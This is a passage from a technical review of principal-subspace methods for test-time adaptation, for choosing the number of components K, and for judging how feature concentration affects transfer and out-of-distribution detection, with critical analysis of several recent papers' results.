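The 0.016 drop on MNIST may be random variation. Nguyen and colleagues don't report variation across runs, and SSA's scores on the same task had a standard deviation of 0.03 in Adachi and colleagues' experiments. If the drop is real, a near-zero τ could explain it more simply than the type of shift. In a network like Adachi and colleagues' SVHN model, whose features have rank 14, τ would be close to zero for any K above 14. The residual term would then divide by a tiny number, which is the problem SSA was meant to avoid.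 Testing several values of K, or adding a small constant to τ, would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Correcting one input at a time

SSA and its extension change the feature extractor, so their effects are not confined to the subspace in which they measure the mismatch. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Latent Subspace Coefficients Search*, describe a method for classifiers whose corrections do stay inside the subspace. ELaTTA, as they call it, leaves every weight unchanged and replaces the feature vector z of each input with

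z + Vᵀp

where the rows of V are the first k source components and p is a list of k coefficients. It looks for the p that makes the prediction most confident, as measured by the entropy of the class probabilities. In the main experiments k is 16. The search has eight rounds, with 12 candidates per round, and each round samples near the best candidates so far. The encoder runs only once per image, because each candidate needs only the linear head.

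Suppose corruption changes a clean feature vector by ξ, with a part ξ∥ inside the subspace and a residual part ξ⊥. After the correction, the squared distance from the clean feature vector is

‖ξ∥ + Vᵀp‖² + ‖ξ⊥‖²

The search can only affect the first term. The residual error stays exactly as it was, whatever p is.

On ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted ImageNet images, ELaTTA raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 55.03% to 57.82% at the highest corruption severity. Using 16 random directions instead of the principal components lowered accuracy to 49.21%, so the choice of directions matters.

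However, the method also improves accuracy when there is no shift to correct:

| Network | Clean, unadapted | Clean, ELaTTA | Corrupted, unadapted | Corrupted, ELaTTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 85.16 | 87.05 | 55.03 | 57.82 |
| ResNet-50 | 70.74 | 76.71 | 12.91 | 15.74 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 78.53 | 85.31 | 27.73 | 31.58 |
| MobileNet-V4 | 71.04 | 79.91 | 14.40 | 16.29 |

ELaTTA improves the three convolutional networks more on clean images than on corrupted ones, so the gap between clean and corrupted accuracy widens. Gaining six to nine points on clean images without using labels is surprising, and the result deserves replication. If the gains are real, ELaTTA mostly improves the classifier in general, and its gains on corrupted images are weak evidence of what corruption did to the features.

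The results by severity support the same conclusion. On images with reduced contrast, ELaTTA raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 7.4 points at severity 1 and 3.1 points at severity 3, but lowered it by 0.5 points at severity 5. A method that reversed the effects of the shift should raise accuracy more when the shift is larger, at least until the features no longer distinguish the classes. Luo and colleagues suggest that the features reach that point at severity 5, where accuracy without adaptation is below 1%.

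That can't be the whole explanation for the vision transformer. Luo and colleagues also tested methods on batches of 64 images, where ELaTTA has to apply the same correction to every image. Its accuracy on low-contrast images was 30.78%, slightly below the 32.04% without adaptation. A method that adjusts additional inputs to the encoder reached 62.78%. The images therefore contained enough information to recognise many of the objects, but a shared correction along 16 directions after the encoder could not recover it. Over all corruptions, the best method that changes the encoder reached 63.21%, compared with 59.53% for ELaTTA.

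The comparison with random directions is also less decisive than it seems. On average, only about 2% of the squared length of a random direction in 768 dimensions lies in a given 16-dimensional subspace. Moving the features along such directions lowered accuracy by almost six points, so the head is probably quite sensitive to movement outside the first 16 components. The exact principal components do not seem essential either. When Luo and colleagues estimated them from only 30 images, the resulting subspaces had an average overlap of 0.61 with the one from 50,000 images (1 means identical). Mean accuracy was 58.69%, slightly higher than with the 50,000-image estimate.

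The gain also depends on stopping the search early. Accuracy hardly changed after two rounds, was highest after eight, and fell below the unadapted level after ten. Confidence and accuracy rise together only up to a point, and Luo and colleagues appear to have found that point using accuracy on the test benchmark.

### Discarding the rest of the feature vector

A more drastic option is to remove the part of each feature vector that lies outside a chosen subspace. *Subspace Alignment for Vision-Language Model Test-time Adaptation* (Zeng, Bao and colleagues, 2026) does this for CLIP, which embeds images and class descriptions in the same space and chooses the class whose text vector t_c has the largest inner product with the image vector v. The paper's method, SubTTA, first adjusts the image encoder's normalisation layers to bring the principal subspace of the images closer to that of the class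 descriptions. It then projects the image vectors onto the text subspace and applies an existing adaptation method.

The full method raised accuracy from 24.54% to 32.15% on ImageNet-C and from 61.16% to 76.33% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Zeng and colleagues also found that the feature vectors of misclassified images had a smaller share of their squared length inside the text subspace, and that stronger corruption reduced this share. They conclude that irrelevant visual information outside the subspace overwhelms the useful information inside it.

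But if the text subspace contains every class description, the part of an image vector outside it has no effect on the scores. Let P be the projection onto the subspace. Since Pt_c = t_c,

(Pv)·t_c = v·(Pt_c) = v·t_c

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so a text subspace of ten or more dimensions can contain all the class descriptions. If it does, removing the part of an image's features outside the subspace cannot change the predicted class. The smaller share of the features inside the subspace may be a sign of corruption, or it may accompany other changes that cause errors.

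The benefit on CIFAR-10 would therefore have to come from the changes to the encoder. The projection can still affect those changes, because the adaptation method computes its loss from the projected vectors. On ImageNet, however, the 1,000 class descriptions can span all 512 dimensions of the smaller CLIP models, so a truncated text subspace leaves out directions that affect the scores. In Zeng and colleagues' ablation, projection without alignment did much worse than the full method, so discarding the residual is not a reliable fix by itself.

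### Simulation surrogates

In the applications described so far, the models have at most a few outputs or a fixed set of classes. *Stabilizing Test-Time Adaptation of High-Dimensional Simulation Surrogates via D-Optimal Statistics* (Zimmel, Setinek and colleagues, 2026) applies subspace alignment to surrogates, which are neural networks that imitate slow engineering simulations. They predict whole fields, such as the stress at every point of a metal sheet, and can have around a million outputs. The target domain consists of settings outside the training range, such as new thicknesses or temperatures.

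With many outputs, the head has a weight matrix W, and SSA's weight for component k naturally generalises to 1 + ‖Wv_k‖. As Zimmel and colleagues write the loss, this weight multiplies the target coordinates but not the source standard deviations. For a component with weight 2, target features identical to the source features would appear to have four times the source variance, and the loss would push the network to halve the target spread along that component. Their software may differ from the written loss. SSA avoids the problem by applying the weight to the divergence itself.

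The method, SATTS, also stores eight labelled source examples, chosen to span as much of the feature space as possible. It penalises errors on these examples during adaptation and also uses the examples to choose the learning rate. The table shows prediction error, so lower is better. The oracle is the best of the adapted models, as judged by target labels.

| Simulation | Unadapted | SSA | SATTS | Oracle |
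|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot rolling | 0.561 | 0.566 | 0.545 | 0.529 |
| Electric motor | 0.109 | 0.336 | 0.109 | 0.108 |
| Sheet metal forming | 0.161 | 0.215 | 0.157 | 0.156 |
| Heatsink | 0.747 | 0.746 | 0.738 | 0.732 |

Plain SSA tripled the error on the motor and raised it by a third on metal forming. SATTS avoids this harm, but it improves results by only 1–3%, and not at all on the motor. The ablation suggests that the safeguards matter most. On the motor, the penalty on source errors reduced the error from 0.336 to 0.204, and choosing the learning rate reduced it to 0.109, the same as before adaptation.

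The motor also has the smallest shift of the four, measured by how easily a classifier can tell source outputs from target outputs. The shift had done little damage, and aligning the features lowered accuracy. Matching distributions therefore does not always restore accuracy, even when the match is along directions that the head uses.

### Inferring the cause from the repair

A correction can work without reversing the cause of the error. In the four-dimensional example, the shift changed the mean output by 1.32, of which 0.62 came from the residual directions v₃ and v₄. Moving every target feature vector by −1.32 along v₂, which lies in the principal subspace and has a head weight of 1, would still restore the original mean output exactly. With one output, any direction the head uses can compensate for any other. ELaTTA's 16 coefficients generally can't cancel arbitrary changes in 1,000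 class scores, but they can still offset part of an error caused by changes in the residual directions.

Methods that change the encoder could improve predictions in even more ways. SSA's loss depends only on the first K coordinates, but its updates to the normalisation layers can also change the output through the residual part. Computing the principal and residual contributions separately for each input would show which one moves the predictions closer to the labels. This would be easy to add to any of the regression experiments because it needs only the stored feature vectors and the labels already used for evaluation.

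Alignment can also remove correct changes in the output. In the California Housing experiment, making the mean feature vectors of inland and coastal areas identical would make the linear head predict the same average price for both, although coastal homes generally cost more. A small gain from alignment could therefore be a larger improvement partly offset by a new error. If alignment doesn't improve predictions, the subspace may still be right and the unlabelled objective wrong.

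Swapping feature parts between paired clean and corrupted images would be a better test here too. Combining the clean image's principal part with the corrupted image's residual fully reverses the shift inside the subspace, without the need to choose an objective or retrain the encoder. If this hybrid recovered much less accuracy than SSA does, SSA's gains would have to come partly from compensation or changes to the residual.

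## How the number of dimensions is chosen

Every method that uses a principal subspace must set K, the number of components to keep. In the last-layer methods described so far, K ranges from 16 in ELaTTA to 100 in SSA and 1,000 in ViM. These methods have different purposes, but researchers also use different rules to choose K, and those rules can give very different values even on the same features.

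### One spectrum, several answers

Suppose a layer has ten units, each with variance 10, and a thousand inputs give these covariance eigenvalues:

40, 24, 13, 9.5, 4.5, 4, 2.5, 1.5, 0.9, 0.1

They add up to 100, so each eigenvalue is also a percentage of the total variance.

| Rule | K |
|---|---|
| Numerical rank, tolerance near machine precision | 10 |
| Numerical rank, tolerance 1% of the largest eigenvalue | 9 |
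| 90% of variance | 5 |
| 95% of variance | 6 |
| 99% of variance | 8 |
| Elbow, largest drop | 1 |
| Elbow, point furthest below the line from first to last | 3 |
| Elbow, largest ratio between neighbours | 9 |
| Classes minus one, for a three-class network | 2 |
| Parallel analysis | 3 |
| Gavish–Donoho threshold, unknown noise level | 4 |
| Stability bound from Subspace Alignment | none |

The simplest rule, a fixed K, is not in the table because it doesn't depend on the spectrum. Using it means assuming that a number that worked for one network will suit another. SSA's default of 100 far exceeds the rank of 14 in the ResNet trained on SVHN, but leaves out about 400 directions in the vision transformer trained on the same images.

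Numerical rank is reliable only when there is a clear gap between the eigenvalues that reflect real variance and those that reflect rounding error. When the eigenvalues shrink gradually, there is no such gap, and the rank depends on the chosen tolerance.

Using a variance threshold means assuming that the discarded variance doesn't matter. Raising the threshold from 90% to 99% adds three components here, but it can add hundreds in a wide layer with a long tail of small eigenvalues.

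The elbow rule assumes that the spectrum falls steeply and then flattens, with the important components before the bend. Researchers often find the bend by eye. In the example, three reasonable definitions of the bend give 1, 3 and 9 dimensions. The second result is nearly a tie between 3 and 5, because the third eigenvalue is 18.1 below the line and the fifth is 17.8 below it. A spectrum that decays smoothly may have no meaningful elbow.

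Keeping one fewer dimension than the number of classes is suitable only for the training features of a classifier that has reached full neural collapse. On ImageNet this rule gives 999 dimensions, more than the 768 that a ViT-Base has.

### Comparison with noise

Parallel analysis keeps the leading components whose eigenvalues exceed those expected from uncorrelated units. To estimate the expected eigenvalues, it shuffles each unit's values across the inputs, which preserves every unit's variance but destroys the correlations, then recomputes the eigenvalues and averages them over many shuffles. In the example, the shuffled eigenvalues would lie roughly between 8 and 12. The third component is kept because its eigenvalue, 13, is above that range. The fourth is dropped because its eigenvalue, 9.5, is below the fourth shuffled eigenvalue, which is about 10.5.

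Even with unlimited inputs, parallel analysis would still discard the fourth component, which certainly exists, because all ten shuffled eigenvalues would equal 10 and the component has only 9.5% of the variance. When all units have equal variance, the rule can only keep directions with more variance than average.

Gavish and Donoho (2014) instead assume that the data matrix is a low-rank signal plus independent noise of equal variance in every entry. For large matrices, they derive the singular-value cutoff that minimises the error in the reconstructed signal. For an n × n matrix with noise of standard deviation σ, the cutoff is (4/√3)√n σ. When σ is unknown, the cutoff is the median singular value times a factor that depends on the matrix's shape, about 2.86 for a square matrix and 1.44 for the thousand-by-ten matrix in the example. In the example, the cutoff corresponds to an eigenvalue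 of about 8.8, so K is 4. If we knew the noise variance was 0.8, the cutoff would be an eigenvalue of about 1.65 and K would be 7.

It is unclear what would count as noise in a trained network. A network in ordinary use gives the same features for the same image each time, so small eigenvalues can reflect real differences between images. The median rule also needs at least half the singular values to be noise. The SVHN regression network has a rank of 14, so its median singular value is essentially zero. The cutoff would be too, and the rule would discard almost nothing that varies.

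### Sampling error in the spectrum

The eigenvalues are estimated from a sample, and N inputs can give at most N − 1 non-zero ones. Suppose a layer has 2,048 directions, all with variance 1. Reaching 95% of the variance takes 1,946 components, but the estimate from a sample of 1,000 inputs can't exceed 999.

Having more inputs than dimensions removes this limit, but the sample eigenvalues are still distorted. If every true eigenvalue were 1, the sample eigenvalues from 8,192 Gaussian inputs would range from about 0.25 to 2.25. This matters most for methods that divide by the eigenvalues, since an estimate of 0.25 instead of 1 quadruples the weight on that direction.

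The estimated directions are also wrong by some angle. For Gaussian features and large N, the estimate of v_j typically tilts towards v_k by about

√(λ_j λ_k / N) / |λ_j − λ_k|

radians. In the example, v₁ tilts towards v₂ by 3.5 degrees and v₅ towards v₆ by 15 degrees. The gap between the eigenvalues, relative to their size, matters more than the size itself. Even v₉ tilts towards v₁₀ by less than one degree, because 0.9 is nine times 0.1. In real networks, however, the small eigenvalues usually lie close together, so their directions mix freely.

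If only the subspace matters, mixing between eigenvectors inside it is harmless, but mixing across its boundary changes the subspace. The 90% rule gives K = 5 in the example, which puts the boundary between two nearly equal eigenvalues, 4.5 and 4, so a different sample could easily give a noticeably different subspace. Choosing K = 4 or K = 6 would make this much less likely.

### The stability bound

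Fernando, Habrard and colleagues (2014) turned this idea into a rule in *Subspace Alignment For Domain Adaptation*. Their method runs PCA separately on source and target data, then finds the linear map that brings the first K source components closest to the first K target components. They wanted a K for which this map would not depend too much on the particular sample.

They start from an existing theorem about n inputs whose size is limited by a constant B. If n is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error in the estimated principal subspace is at most

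4B / (√n (λ_K − λ_{K+1})) × (1 + √(ln(1/δ)/2))

The alignment multiplies the projection onto the source subspace by the projection onto the target subspace. Fernando and colleagues apply the theorem to each projection and add the errors. To keep the total below a chosen limit γ, it is enough that

λ_K − λ_{K+1} ≥ (1 + √(ln(2/δ)/2)) × 16 K^(3/2) B / (γ√n)

Here n is the smaller of the two sample sizes, and the gap on the left is the smaller of the two domains' gaps. The largest K that satisfies this condition is the upper limit for a further search.

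The bound makes sense if B limits the squared length of a feature vector. It can't be right as printed, with B limiting the length, because doubling every feature leaves the subspaces unchanged but multiplies the eigenvalue gap by four and B by only two.

The condition depends on the gap directly after component K, and an earlier gap may be smaller. A K below the upper limit is therefore not necessarily safe, although Fernando and colleagues also state that every such K is. In the example, K = 5 would need about five times as many inputs as K = 6 to satisfy the condition.

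The bound is also very loose. Suppose both domains have the example's spectrum, no squared length exceeds 200, δ is 0.1 and γ is 1. The bound then requires about 200,000 inputs even for K = 1, and 3.3 million for K = 2. Yet with only a thousand inputs, the estimate of v₁ is typically off by about four degrees. To get a usable answer, a researcher has to choose a much larger γ, so γ replaces K as the tuning parameter. The result is useful only qualitatively. It implies that K should be set at a large gap in the spectrum, and that smaller gaps become acceptable with more data.

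For data with very many dimensions, Fernando and colleagues offer an alternative that needs less computation. It estimates the intrinsic dimension of each domain from distances between neighbours and uses that as the number of components. But intrinsic dimension can be far below the number of linear dimensions the features span, as with the closed curve in 100 dimensions. The estimator also assumes that the density of points is constant within a small ball. Fernando and colleagues set the ball's radius to the average distance between pairs of points, so the ball will often contain a large part of the dataset.

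An inaccurate subspace may still be good enough, since ELaTTA worked as well with components estimated from 30 images as from 50,000. Luo and colleagues also tested intermediate sample sizes, drawing five samples of each. Mean accuracy was 58.12% with 1,000 images and 57.89% with 5,000, even though overlap with the 50,000-image subspace rose from 0.82 to 0.96. Using more images mainly made accuracy more consistent, as its standard deviation across samples fell from about one point to 0.16.

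### Testing K on held-out source data

The rules above do not involve testing whether the network still works without the discarded directions. Richter, Shenk and colleagues (2021) tested this for image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 in *Feature Space Saturation during Training*. They projected the output of every hidden layer onto enough principal components to retain a chosen share of its variance, then measured accuracy on validation images. They looked for the smallest share that caused no detectable change in accuracy.

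The table shows the average change over 26 trained copies of VGG13, a convolutional network.

| Variance kept in every layer | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | +0.17 |
| 99.6% | +0.05 (not significant) |
| 99.4% | −0.37 |
| 99% | −1.78 |

The rule gave a threshold of 99.6% for VGG13 and 99.95% for the deeper VGG19, where 1,841 of 5,860 dimensions were enough across all layers. Richter and colleagues cite other studies that fixed the threshold in advance at 99% or 99.9%. On VGG13, a 99% threshold would have lowered performance by almost two points, and 99.9% would have raised it slightly.

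These thresholds are probably stricter than the last layer alone would need, because Richter and colleagues projected all the hidden layers at once and the errors can accumulate. According to their description, they also projected the raw activations without first subtracting the mean, which removes any part of the mean outside the subspace. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from changing the mean rather than from discarding variance. Their test may also have missed small losses in accuracy, and using more than 26 networks could have revealed them and led to a higher threshold.

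Fernando and colleagues also finish with a performance test. They train on one half of the labelled source data, test on the other, and choose the K with the lowest error among values up to the limit from their bound. Because the test uses labels, it can keep a low-variance direction that helps with the task. But it assumes that the best K for the source domain is also the best for the target, which can't be checked with source data.

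In their comparison of out-of-distribution detectors, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier project features onto enough components to preserve a fixed share of the variance, and tune the detectors' PCA dimensions on source validation images. This tuning favours settings that make a detector good at finding the classifier's mistakes. Unfamiliar images may need a different setting, but tuning on them would defeat the purpose of a detector for unknown data.

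Their results suggest that the best subspace also depends on the score. For convolutional networks, the reconstruction error worked better in all 32 comparisons when it was computed in a separate subspace for the predicted class. A score based on the angle between the features and the head's weights got significantly worse with the same change.

### How adaptation results depend on K

Adachi and colleagues tested SSA with K between 10 and 2,048. The table shows R² on target data for K up to the default of 100.

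| K | SVHN to MNIST | Corrupted faces | Biwi Kinect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.494 | 0.693 | 0.688 |
| 25 | 0.538 | 0.717 | 0.761 |
| 50 | 0.524 | 0.728 | 0.767 |
| 75 | 0.516 | 0.732 | 0.774 |
| 100 | 0.511 | 0.731 | 0.778 |
| Unadapted | 0.406 | −0.678 | 0.706 |
| Rank of source features | 14 | 76 | about 35 |

If the number of dimensions, K, is too small, adaptation can do worse than no adaptation, as it does on Biwi Kinect with K = 10. Results differ little for K between 25 and 100. The drop from 0.538 to 0.511 on MNIST is about one standard deviation across runs.

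Large values of K made the loss unstable or caused it to diverge on two of the three tasks, starting at K = 400 on MNIST and K = 1,000 on Biwi Kinect. On corrupted faces, K of 1,000 or more still gave good scores.

On California Housing, where the layer has 100 units and the features have rank 40, R² was 0.496 with one component (K = 1), 0.625 with 5, 0.639 with 10 and 0.625 with 25. The scores at K = 5 and K = 25 still improve on the unadapted model's 0.605, but by less than at K = 10. From K = 50 upwards, the loss was unstable or diverged. SSA's published score of 0.639 on this dataset therefore comes from the best K in the sweep, and the default of 100 would have failed.

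Adachi and colleagues conclude that the rank of the source features is a good guide to K, which would let users choose K before seeing any target data. The evidence is mixed. The best K was 25, 75, 100 and 10 for ranks of 14, 76, about 35 and 40, respectively, so it ranged from a quarter of the rank to about three times it. On the three image tasks, a K near the rank would have performed almost as well as the best K. On California Housing, the rank lies between a value of K that worked and one that failed.

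The sweep also suggests that the eigenvalues beyond the measured rank are small but not zero, unless the software adds a constant to them. Zero eigenvalues would make SSA's loss infinite, but adaptation on MNIST reached 0.496 with K = 200.

The advantage of principal components over individual units also depends on K. On Biwi Kinect, components did much better at K = 100, but units did better at K = 10, scoring 0.737 against 0.688, and 1,000 units scored 0.755. Much of the apparent benefit of PCA on that dataset therefore comes from comparing the two at K = 100. The benefit is more robust on MNIST, because no tested number of units scored above 0.35.

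In ELaTTA, the best number of components, K, depends on how long the search runs. Luo and colleagues tried 8, 16 and 32. With 8, accuracy peaked after four rounds and was below the unadapted level after eight. With 16 or 32, it peaked after eight rounds, and the default of 16 gave the highest accuracy overall. After ten rounds, all three were worse than no adaptation. ELaTTA also tries more candidates per round when K is larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of subspace size.

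### Choosing K for a purpose

Someone who only wants to describe how concentrated the features are doesn't need to choose K. A plot of explained variance against K shows the K needed to reach any threshold, and reporting the number of inputs lets readers judge the sampling error.

When aligning domains, each extra component adds to the loss even if nothing has shifted, because the mean and variance of a batch of 64 inputs differ slightly by chance from those of the full source data. With Gaussian features, this adds about 0.03 per component to SSA's unweighted loss, whatever the eigenvalue, or about 3 in total for K = 100. The network then adapts partly to these chance differences, which may be one reason the MNIST scores decline above K = 25. The subspace should therefore be small, but it still has to contain the directions the head uses.

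Detecting unfamiliar inputs from their residuals calls for a larger K. If K is too small, the residual includes ordinary differences between familiar images, which can hide an unusual deviation. If K is close to D, however, hardly any residual is left. Detectors that divide by the residual variances also need accurate estimates of the smallest eigenvalues, which require many more inputs than dimensions.

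A rule that chooses K from the source variance alone cannot guarantee that the subspace contains the directions that matter for the output, because it gives the same K whatever the head's weights are. Training constrains those weights, but the variance is still partly arbitrary. In a simple ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its head weight by ten leaves every prediction unchanged. However, it makes the unit's variance a hundred times larger, which can change the principal subspace.

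It helps to include the head in the rule by choosing K to preserve a share of the output variance on source data, the sum of (w·v_k)²λ_k, instead of the feature variance. Suppose the head in the ten-eigenvalue example has weight 1 along v₁, 5 along v₈, 5 along v₁₀ and zero elsewhere. The output variance is 40 + 37.5 + 2.5 = 80. Keeping 95% of the feature variance gives K = 6, which preserves only half the output variance, while keeping 95% of the output variance gives K = 8.

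Even the second rule discards v₁₀, which contributes only 3% of the output variance on source data. If the target domain shifts the features by 2 along v₁₀, the output changes by 10, more than its standard deviation of 8.9 on source data. Detecting such a shift requires target data, but the data can be unlabelled, because computing w⊥·δ⊥, the change in the mean output due to the shift outside the subspace, requires only the head's weights and the mean feature vectors of the source and target data.

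## Whether stronger concentration helps or harms on new domains

Choosing a small K discards directions after training. Training can have a similar effect by concentrating the features more strongly, and there are reasonable arguments that this could help or harm performance on new data.

The argument for concentration is that suppressing variation that doesn't help predict the training labels leaves the head less noise to overfit. Ansuini and colleagues found that image classifiers with lower intrinsic dimension in the last hidden layer tended to have higher test accuracy. Li and Xu's bound on the gap between training and test error tightens as the effective rank, as they define it, falls. However, both results concern test data from the training distribution.

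Stronger concentration may harm performance on new domains because variation that is irrelevant to one task may be essential to another. For example, a network that only has to recognise dogs can map every breed to the same point, and no new head could then distinguish a beagle from a poodle.

Low variance alone does not destroy information, because a new head can compensate with larger weights. However, gradient descent learns such weights slowly, so a briefly trained head may do badly even when the features contain enough information for the task.

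"Performance on new domains" can mean any of three outcomes:

- accuracy on the same classes in a new setting, with the original head
- transfer to new classes, with the feature extractor frozen and a new head trained on labelled examples
- detection of inputs unlike the training data

Stronger concentration could help with some tasks on new domains and harm others. A network that maps all dogs to one point might recognise dogs in blurred photographs and flag aeroplanes as unfamiliar, yet be useless for identifying breeds.

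### Transfer and depth

In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) measured how well each layer of trained image classifiers transfers to new classes. They fitted a linear classifier, called a linear probe, to each layer's output. On the training task, probe accuracy levelled off well before the last layer. They call the remaining layers the tunnel, which begins where a probe reaches 95% or 98% of the network's final accuracy.

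| Network | Layers | Training data | Tunnel begins (95%) | Tunnel begins (98%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 13 | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 5 |
| VGG-19 | 19 | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | 19 | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 8 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 29 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | CIFAR-100 | 29 | 30 |

The numerical rank of the features fell inside the tunnel, ending near the number of classes in the fully connected networks and VGGs trained on CIFAR-10. In VGG-19, the rank of the deeper layers collapsed within the first 75 training steps, long before neural collapse, which appears late in training.

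Masarczyk and colleagues then took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and fitted probes to classify images from ten CIFAR-100 classes. Probe accuracy was usually highest just before the tunnel, and inside the tunnel it fell along with the rank of the features. Networks trained on fewer classes had longer tunnels and transferred worse.

In another experiment, a VGG-19 was trained on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. Combining its early layers from after the second task with its tunnel from after the first, and retraining the head, gave 56.1% accuracy on the first task. A head attached directly to the early layers reached 74.4%, so the tunnel lowered accuracy by 18 points. Mixing layers from the two stages probably didn't cause the drop, because swapping only the tunnels had hardly changed accuracy.

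This is good evidence that late layers can harm transfer, but weaker evidence that low rank is the reason, because layers also differ in width and in how specialised their features are. In a standard VGG-19 with 32-pixel images, the seventh layer outputs 16,384 numbers and the final feature vector has 512. A probe that reads the whole seventh layer therefore has many more inputs, whatever their rank.

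### Predicting transfer from source features

In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) compared whole networks instead of layers. They asked whether measurements on source features alone could predict transfer to new classes.

Their measures describe the cloud of feature vectors that each class forms. Suppose we project the features onto random subspaces of lower and lower dimension. Let N_crit be the smallest dimension at which a linear boundary can still separate the classes at least half the time. Then

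N_crit = P · D_eff / [Ψ_eff (1 + 1/R_eff²)]

where P is the number of classes. The effective radius R_eff is the spread within a class relative to the distance of its centre from the origin. The effective dimension D_eff counts the directions in which a class varies, giving more weight to the points that matter for separating it from other classes. The utility Ψ_eff lies between 0 and 1, and is low when a network has compressed its classes without making them much easier to separate.

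D_eff is not the dimension of the principal subspace. In a fully collapsed network with 1,000 classes, features do not vary within any class, but they vary along 999 directions across classes.

According to the formula, halving D_eff with the other quantities fixed halves N_crit, so the source classes become easier to separate. But Chou and colleagues found that lower D_eff was associated with worse transfer.

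They first trained networks from five architecture families on CIFAR-10. They used two optimisers, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and AdamW, with 16 combinations of learning rate and weight decay and three random seeds for each. All the networks had training accuracy above 99% and test accuracy between 88% and 95%. They then fitted linear probes for CIFAR-100 and for ImageNet images shrunk to 32 pixels. Effective dimension, utility and the participation ratio within classes all predicted probe accuracy consistently, while source accuracy was a weak predictor. Numerical rank also predicted probe accuracy in most settings.

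Higher effective dimension is associated with better transfer only among networks that have learned the source task about equally well. Networks with random weights have very high effective dimension but transfer badly.

Chou and colleagues next tested 20 architectures from the PyTorch library, each with an older and a newer set of ImageNet weights. The newer weights are always more accurate on ImageNet. They predicted that the set with higher D_eff and Ψ_eff would transfer better, and made no prediction if either difference was within the estimation error. This gave predictions for 14 architectures on nine datasets, and 92 of the 126 were correct (73%). They report that the usual approach, choosing the weights with higher ImageNet accuracy, was correct 37% of the time.

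The 37% appears to cover all 20 architectures, since 67 out of 180 is 37.22%. On the 14 architectures where the geometric rule made a prediction, the results imply that choosing the more accurate weights would be right only 32% of the time. However, the rule chose the older weights for 13 of those 14. Always choosing the older weights would have been right 67% of the time, and the rule's entire advantage over that comes from one architecture, Wide ResNet. On the six architectures where the rule made no prediction, the older and newer weights each won about half the comparisons, which counts in the rule's favour.

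The size of the change in D_eff does not reliably predict the change in transfer accuracy. In ResNet-152, D_eff fell only from 9.48 with the older weights to 9.14 with the newer ones, yet accuracy at identifying aircraft models fell from 35% to 23%. In the vision transformer ViT-L, D_eff fell much further, from 9.56 to 6.49, and accuracy on the same task rose from 45% to 56%. The rule held on only four of nine datasets for ViT-L and one of nine for the larger ViT-H.

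This evidence is correlational, because the two sets of weights come from different training recipes, which may affect both dimension and transfer. Any harm is also specific to frozen features. When Chou and colleagues fine-tuned whole networks on flowers and cars, both sets of weights reached similar accuracy.

### Which unseen classes separate

A theoretical analysis suggests that the number of directions matters less than whether they suit the new classes. Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream*, study a network with one hidden layer after a single gradient step, in the limit where the numbers of examples, input dimensions and hidden units grow together. For two equally large training classes with labels yᵢ = 1 and yᵢ = −1, define

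β = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ

Yoo and colleagues prove that the trained features have two dominant parts. One comes from the random initial weights. The other is learned and depends on an input x only through β·x, where β is half the difference between the mean inputs of the two classes.

Now take two unseen classes with mean inputs μ₁ and μ₂. To first order, the average inner product between their learned features is proportional to

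(β·μ₁)(β·μ₂)

The classes point in opposite directions and are easy to separate when the product is large and negative, and they overlap when it is large and positive. For a single class, the corresponding quantity, (β·μ)², measures how consistently its features point the same way.

If the network learned to distinguish cars from birds, it should also separate trucks from sparrows well. Trucks and buses should each form a coherent cluster, but the two clusters will probably overlap because both fall on the car side of the car–bird distinction.

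With K training classes, each pair of classes has its own β, proportional to the difference between the two class means. Ten classes give 45 pairs, but their β vectors span at most nine dimensions of input space. Differences between new inputs that lie outside this subspace affect the features only through the random part.

Experiments on photographs of cars, birds and retail products mostly agreed with this account. Unseen classes usually clustered better when they came from the same domain as the training classes. Adding related training classes helped, while adding unrelated ones did not.

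The analysis doesn't fully explain harm from concentration, because a single gradient step can't reproduce the compression that builds up over a full training run. Yoo and colleagues also measure how well features cluster without training a new head, and a trained head might find useful differences in the random part.

### Controlling collapse

Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, come closest to an experiment that changes concentration directly. They trained classifiers on 100 ImageNet classes and tried to get weak collapse in the encoder's output and strong collapse in the projector that follows it. A penalty on the encoder's output pushes each feature vector away from its nearest neighbour, which keeps the classes spread out. The projector has two layers with fixed weights designed to encourage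 collapse.

The table shows averages over eight other datasets. Spread is the variation within classes relative to the variation between them, so a lower value means stronger collapse. Transfer error is the error of a new head trained on the new classes. Detection error is the percentage of unfamiliar images that the energy score accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Random guessing gives 95%.

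| Network | Features | Spread | Source error | Transfer error | Detection error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | Encoder | 2.18 | 15.5 | 41.9 | 87.6 |
| VGG17 | Projector | 0.39 | 12.6 | 66.4 | 65.1 |
| VGG17 | Ordinary network | 0.77 | 12.2 | 49.5 | 94.9 |
| ResNet-18 | Encoder | 1.76 | 20.1 | 47.7 | 86.2 |
| ResNet-18 | Projector | 0.34 | 16.1 | 63.1 | 69.7 |
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary network | 1.11 | 15.4 | 49.4 | 97.4 |
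| ViT-Tiny | Encoder | 5.77 | 33.9 | 52.6 | 90.9 |
| ViT-Tiny | Projector | 2.75 | 32.0 | 63.5 | 83.2 |
| ViT-Tiny | Ordinary network | 2.47 | 31.8 | 52.7 | 90.2 |

In each network Harun and colleagues studied, the more collapsed projector does better on the source task and at detection, but its transfer error is 11 to 25 points higher. They conclude that no single feature space can be best for both detection and transfer.

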